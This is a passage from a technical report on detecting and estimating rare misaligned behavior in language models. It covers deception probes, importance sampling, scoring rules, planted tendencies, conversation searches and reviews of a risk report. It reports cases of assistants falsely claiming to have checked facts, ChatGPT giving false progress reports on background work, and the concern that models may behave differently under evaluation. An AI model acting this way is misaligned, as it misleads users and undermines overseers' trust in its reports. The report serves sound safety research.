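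Artificial examples can also mislead probes. Gupta and colleagues tested two existing deception probes on honest text that superficially resembled deception, such as sarcasm and games in which the user asks for only wrong answers. The probes often flagged this text as deceptive.

Results from one framing can still be informative about others. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked models for 16 different judgments or decisions about each of 500 cases in three domains, including kidney disease screening. For highly capable models, a single inferred degree of belief predicted answers to other prompts, ranking pairs of answers correctly about 80% to 95% of the time. This is some reason to expect consistency across framings, but the study concerned beliefs rather than misbehavior, and training made misbehavior in Saxena's models depend heavily on one instruction.

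Gupta and colleagues recommend matching each claim to the evidence behind it. A test result supports a claim about how often a behavior occurs under a particular setup and judge. Researchers need further experiments to show that the behavior causes harm in realistic use or to explain why it happens. Critics might answer that waiting for such evidence is dangerous when a missed failure could be catastrophic. Gupta and colleagues agree that weak evidence can justify monitoring and follow-up work, as long as nobody presents it as settled.

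### Tests drawn from real use

Prompts from real conversations reduce both kinds of error. They contain the conditions that users create, in roughly the right proportions, and show fewer signs of a test. If OpenAI's simulation method were applied to 1.3 million conversations with the imagined browsing assistant, about 260 would involve a failed tool and about 130 would contain a false claim. But the simulation has to reproduce the tool failures, or the measured rate will be zero again.

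Finding failures that nobody has thought to look for is a separate problem. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses reasoning models to search past ChatGPT conversations for signs that a user has become more upset or frustrated, and then to assess whether something the assistant did could be responsible. Other steps group the problems into common themes. The conversations come only from users whose settings allow this use of their data.

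In one example, which is close to a false claim of checking, ChatGPT repeatedly promised to work in the background and gave delivery times, although it could not do such work. After waiting for hours, the user became frustrated, and the assistant contradicted its earlier reports of progress. A tester who asked single questions would not have seen this failure, because it depends on the user coming back later.

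Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain a violation of OpenAI's rules for its models' behavior. Searching those conversations is a more efficient way to find violations, but it could still miss most of them. If mood worsened in 10% of conversations, and those were twice as likely as the others to contain a violation, they would contain only about 18% of all violations. Some violations give the user no reason to be upset, such as when the assistant gives the right opening hours but falsely claims to have checked them.

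Searches of past records can also miss whole groups of conversations. Anthropic found three of its four security incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have had internet access. The search left out a set of transcripts that included the fourth. Anthropic then ran an automated scan of about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

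### A reassuring result from an uncertain method

The same difficulty affects assessments of a developer's models as a whole. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as limitations that awareness of evaluations may be more common than the company believes, and that some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's conclusion that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought this was probably right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied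 entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

A clean result is much weaker evidence that a model lacks a tendency if the test could easily have missed it. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a serious hidden tendency, and the test finds nothing 95% of the time when the tendency is absent. If the test also finds nothing 80% of the time when the tendency is present, a clean result lowers the developer's estimate only from 10% to 8.6%. If the test misses the tendency just 10% of the time, a clean result lowers the estimate to 1.2%.

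## How can an estimate be checked when the truth is too rare to count?

To learn how often a method misses a tendency, researchers test it in cases where they know the true rate. They usually get that rate by drawing enough plain samples to count the bad answers. This works only for behaviors common enough to count, which least need a special method.

### The error in a brute-force reference

Angell and colleagues checked their importance-sampling estimates against 10,000 plain responses to each request. If ten of those responses are harmful, the 95% interval for the rate runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%. (Their footnote misprints the upper end as 0.018%, which is below the lower end.) An estimate could therefore be wrong by a factor of nearly two and still pass this check. Reducing the standard error to 10% of the rate takes about 100 harmful responses. That requires a million responses to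 each request if the rate is 1 in 10,000, and 100 million if it is 1 in a million.

They also left out every request with no harmful responses in the reference sample. That removed about 257 of the 313 requests for Olmo-3-7B and 228 for Phi-4, including most of those for which a special method would be most useful. It also distorts the comparison for the remaining requests with the lowest true rates. A request with a true rate of 1 in 100,000 has about a 10% chance of producing a harmful response in 10,000 tries. If it does, its reference rate will be at least 1 in 10,000, so a perfect estimate would look at least ten times too low.

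In the other direction, the researchers raised any estimate below 1 in a million to 1 in a million before comparing. If importance sampling returned zero for a request with a reference rate of 1 in 10,000, the error would therefore count as only 100-fold.

Noise in the reference can also make a good method look bad. Liu and colleagues report a 26% error for their best version of Weighted Ensemble on requests about illegal goods. Their reference rate of 0.25% comes from 10,000 samples, or about 25 harmful responses, so it has a relative standard error of about 20%.

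Small models allow much larger reference samples. Wu and Hilton ran 4.3 billion prompts through each of their small models, which gives a relative standard error of about 5% at a rate of 1 in 10 million, 15% at 1 in 100 million and 48% at 1 in a billion. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu checked whether this noise had affected their results by removing the targets with the fewest hits. With those targets removed, their method, GA-AMLS, no longer beat QLD on every model under a loss that treats overestimates and underestimates alike. It still beat QLD at all three model sizes on targets with 50 to 200 hits, so noise doesn't fully explain its advantage on rare targets.

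So far, researchers have checked estimates of very low rates on very small models, and estimates of moderately low rates on models with billions of parameters. Nobody has used brute force to check a rate of 1 in 100 million for a realistic behavior in a large model. A developer can at least look for a trend in a method's errors as the behavior gets rarer. If its estimates are double the true rate at 1 in 1,000 and ten times the true rate at 1 in 100,000, its estimate at 1 in 10 million is probably even further off.

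The AUROC test of Logit Path Extrapolation depended less on exact references, but it checked only the order of the estimates, not their size.

### Scoring estimates of tiny rates

Squared error, the usual measure for numerical estimates, gives almost no weight to rare behaviors. If the true rate is 10% and the estimate is 11%, the squared error is 10⁻⁴. If the true rate is 1 in a million and the estimate is zero, the squared error is 10⁻¹². By this measure, the small error on the common behavior is 100 million times as bad as missing the rare one entirely.

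Squaring the difference between the logarithms fixes that, but it rewards the wrong answer when the estimator is unsure. Suppose the evidence makes rates of 1 in a million and 100 in a million equally likely. Their geometric mean, 10 in a million, then scores best. But a developer planning for a million responses should expect 50.5 bad answers on average. A *proper* scoring rule avoids this because the estimator gets the best expected score by reporting the average.

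Wu and Hilton used a proper rule called the Itakura–Saito loss. With p as the true rate and q as the estimate, it is

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

The loss is zero when the estimate is exact, and it depends only on the ratio of the two rates, so a tenfold error counts the same at 1 in 1,000 as at 1 in a billion. Underestimates cost more than overestimates:

| Size of the error | Loss if the estimate is too low | Loss if the estimate is too high |
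|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 6.7 | 1.4 |
| 100-fold | 94.4 | 3.6 |
| 1,000-fold | 992.1 | 5.9 |

When q = 0, p/q is infinite, so a single estimate of zero makes a method's average loss infinite. Wu and Hilton therefore had to adjust the estimates before scoring them.

Parulekar and Liu instead changed the loss. Their Shifted-Power Bregman loss is

p^(α−2) × ∫ (t − p) / (t + ε)^α dt, integrated from t = p to t = q

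The integral adds up a cost over all the rates between the truth and the estimate. Rates near zero have the greatest weight, and a larger α increases that weight, which makes underestimates more expensive. The small constant ε keeps the weight finite at zero. When α is 2 and ε is zero, the formula gives the Itakura–Saito loss. These are the losses for tenfold errors when ε is negligible:

| α | Estimate ten times too low | Estimate ten times too high |
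|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 6.7 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 40.5 | 0.4 |

The choice of α can change which method has the lowest average loss. On the one-layer model, raising α from 1.5 to 2 increased GA-AMLS's average loss from 17 to 670 but cut QLD's from 67 to 7.9, because QLD mostly overestimates. A few bad cases can dominate these averages. On the two-layer model, just one of the eight prompt distributions (hexadecimal) accounts for about 93% of GA-AMLS's loss at α = 2.

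An estimate of zero still produces a very large loss. With the ε that Parulekar and Liu used at α = 2, estimating zero for a rate of 1 in a million gives a loss of about 3 million. The losses of methods that often return zero therefore depend heavily on ε, although the ranking of QLD and GA-AMLS hardly changed when they varied it.

They suggest an α of 1.5 for comparing methods, about 2 for overseeing a product, and 3 to 6 for auditing catastrophic risks. But at α = 3, the penalty for an overestimate is never more than 0.5, which is also the penalty for an estimate at half the true rate. A method that reported a rate of 100% for every behavior would therefore score better than one whose estimates were always slightly less than half the true rate. An auditor who uses an α of 3 or more should also report the result at 1.5, and should choose both values before seeing any estimates.

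### Checks that need no reference

When the true rate is unknown, the usual check on importance sampling is the effective sample size. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (2018) criticizes the standard formula because it never falls below 1, even when the estimate has infinite variance and is useless. *Advances in Importance Sampling* (2021) adds that the formula is derived using assumptions that rarely hold.

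The formula is also misleading when a method copies its samples. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* points out that when the weights are equal, the formula counts every sample, even if they are all copies of one. This may explain an odd result from Liu and colleagues. When they grouped partial responses at random, the effective sample size was 4,085, more than five times that of their better groupings, yet 91% of the runs gave an estimate of zero.

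Other checks use the same weights, so they can fail too. *Counterfactual Learning of Stochastic Policies with Continuous Actions* (2020) gives an example in which a low effective sample size, a wide confidence interval and an average weight far from 1 all reveal the same bad estimate. In the phone-claim example, all three look fine even though the estimate is one-eleventh of the true rate. Chatterjee and Diaconis proved more generally that if a researcher stops sampling when the estimated variance falls below some tolerance, the sample size will very probably be below a limit that depends only on the tolerance, not on how hard the problem is.

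Comparing proposal models built in different ways gives information that the weights can't. *Beyond Effective Sample Size* (2026) notes that two runs with similar effective sample sizes can rely on very different sets of proposals, and suggests also measuring the effective number of proposals. A proposal that misses a kind of bad answer gives an estimate that is too low, so when two proposals' estimates disagree, the higher one is usually closer to the truth, provided that a person has confirmed its bad answers.

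The developer can also test a proposal on bad answers from other sources, such as user reports, the other proposal or earlier checkpoints. Each answer takes one pass through each model. In the phone-claim example, the weight of a single phone claim from a user report would show that the proposal almost never makes such claims.

### Planting a known tendency

A developer can also give a model a tendency on purpose and test which methods detect it. Nadaf did the first of these by adding a set of directions associated with misalignment to an untouched model's activations. As he increased the strength, the rate of misaligned answers rose from 0.0% to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4%, and at least 98% of responses stayed coherent. A random vector of the same size caused no misalignment at any strength.

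A series like this can test any of the methods. The developer would add more strengths between those that gave 0.0% and 0.3%, where a small test would find nothing, and have someone run each method without knowing which model is which. A useful measure should rise with the strength and stay flat for the random vector. The strength has to stay moderate. At Nadaf's next setting, 87% of the coherent responses were misaligned, but the measured rate fell because so many responses became incoherent and dropped out of the count.

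Steered models may be too easy a test, because a probe along the direction added by steering will necessarily detect it. When Nadaf removed the steering directions from a fine-tuned model during text generation, misalignment fell by only 36%, so most of the trained behavior depended on something else. The series should therefore include models that acquired the tendency through training.

Planting an exact rate is also possible. Suppose a program passes 1 request in 10,000 to a copy of the assistant that claims, half the time, to have consulted a made-up archive. The original assistant would essentially never mention that archive, so the combined system's rate is 1 in 20,000. The probability of any response is also known:

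p(x) = 0.9999 × p_original(x) + 0.0001 × p_copy(x)

The developer can set the rate as low as they like and still know its true value. This tests the sampling, the weights and the judge, but it can't test a probe, because the system is two networks rather than one.

Planted models can also calibrate a monitor if they cover enough kinds of misbehavior. Nghiem and colleagues' monitor missed 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints when they removed all the harmful-advice data from its calibration set, and 68% when they also removed the extreme-sports data.

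Harmless fine-tunes serve as controls, showing how far a measure moves when the tendency hasn't changed. If the suspect data has no special effect, the suspect run is as likely as any control run to have the highest reading. With four controls, it will come first by chance one time in five. Reducing that chance to the usual 5% threshold takes 19 controls.

### An audit of the two checkpoints

Suppose the developer tests the two imagined checkpoints and gets the results below. All the numbers are invented. For the four control runs, the developer repeated the further training with honest answers in place of the suspect examples.

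| Measurement | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint | Change in the control runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims in 10,000 responses, one per prompt | 0 | 0 | None found |
| Average log-probability margin of 50 false claims over matched honest answers | −31 nats | −26 nats | +0.5 to +2 nats |
| Rate from importance sampling (95% interval) | 1.5 in 100,000 (0.4 to 6) | 9 in 100,000 (2.3 to 36) | Not measured |
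| Probe score relative to labeled examples | 0.10 | 0.18 | −0.01 to +0.03 |

The zero counts put both rates below about 30 in 100,000 for prompts like these, if the judge misses few false claims. They are not evidence against an increase, because at a rate of 9 in 100,000, a sample of 10,000 responses would contain no false claims about 41% of the time.

The margin and the probe score both rose more than in any control run. The log-probability of the false claims rose by 6 nats and that of the honest answers by 1, so the margin grew because the false claims became more likely. But each measure would rise most in this run, out of the five, 20% of the time by chance. The two chances can't simply be multiplied, because one change in style could affect both measures.

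A 5-nat rise in score also can't be converted into a rate of misaligned answers. The three models that Haseeb and Tahir fine-tuned had almost identical rises but different rates.

The importance-sampling intervals overlap, but this doesn't mean that the rates are equal. The relevant interval is the one for their ratio, which is estimated at 6. If the two estimates have independent errors, the ratio's 95% interval runs from about 0.8 to 43, so the data are compatible with anything from a slight fall to a fortyfold rise.

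The developer can conclude that the training changed the model and probably made false claims of checking more likely on these prompts, but can't yet say by how much. They also can't call the later checkpoint safe, because a rate of 9 in 100,000 would mean about 90 false claims in a million responses.

The best next measurement reuses the existing responses. The two importance-sampling estimates used responses from separate proposal models, so chance could have raised one estimate and lowered the other. The developer should pool both sets of responses and score every response under both checkpoints and both proposals. If each proposal generated half of the responses, the denominator of each weight is the average of the two proposals' probabilities for that response. Both estimates then depend on the same bad answers, so much of the sampling error cancels out of their ratio. If the logarithms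 of the two estimates have a correlation of 0.9, and the ratio and the individual intervals stay the same, the interval for the ratio narrows to about 3 to 11.

That would be good evidence of a real increase in the kinds of false claim the proposals can produce. A ratio close to 1 with a narrow interval would suggest that the margin and the probe had responded to something else, or that the increase was in claims the proposals almost never make. In either case, the developer should build a third proposal by a different method to look for such claims. To decide whether to release the later checkpoint, the developer also needs about 100,000 plain responses, with a person reading the flagged ones. At the estimated rate, these would include about nine false claims, regardless of which kinds the proposals had missed.

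### Choosing a method

The costs below are mostly those of the published experiments, and some of them come from very small models.

| Method | Access needed | What it reports | Cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | Responses | Judged rate, or an upper bound | 300,000 clean responses to bound a rate at 1 in 100,000 | Judge errors, and conditions missing from the test |
| Log-probability of chosen answers | Token log-probabilities | A change in score, not a rate | One pass per answer | Changes in style |
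| Importance sampling | Log-probabilities from both models, and internals for steering | Per-prompt rate | 500 to 1,000 responses per prompt, plus building the proposal | Bad answers the proposal almost never gives |
| Weighted Ensemble | Ability to continue a partial response, and ideally activations | Per-prompt rate | 1,000 to 14,000 responses per run, and several runs | Poor grouping, and large differences between runs |
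| Repeated rewriting (Markov chain Monte Carlo) | Ability to continue a partial response | Probability of extreme values on a graded scale | Millions of short responses | Chains that get stuck, or no suitable scale |
| Logit Path Extrapolation | Logits from both models | Per-prompt rate | 10 to 100 responses at each blend | The line bends where there is no data |
| Amplification of a training change | Logits from both checkpoints | Examples, not a rate | Tens to hundreds of responses | Behavior created by the amplification |
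| Splitting on prompts | Responses | Rate over artificial prompts | A few thousand queries | Prompts unlike those of real users |
| QLD and GA-AMLS | Activations | Share of prompts that produce one token | 65,536 passes, then about a second (QLD) or seven minutes (GA-AMLS) per token | Wrong assumptions about the activations |
| Forecast from the highest rates | Per-prompt rates from another method | Highest rate among many more prompts | Rates for 100 to 1,000 prompts | Kinds of prompt missing from the test, and the shape of the tail |
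| Activation probe | Activations and labeled examples | A score, or a rate after calibration | One pass per prompt, plus calibration | Unrelated changes in the activations, and calibration that doesn't transfer |
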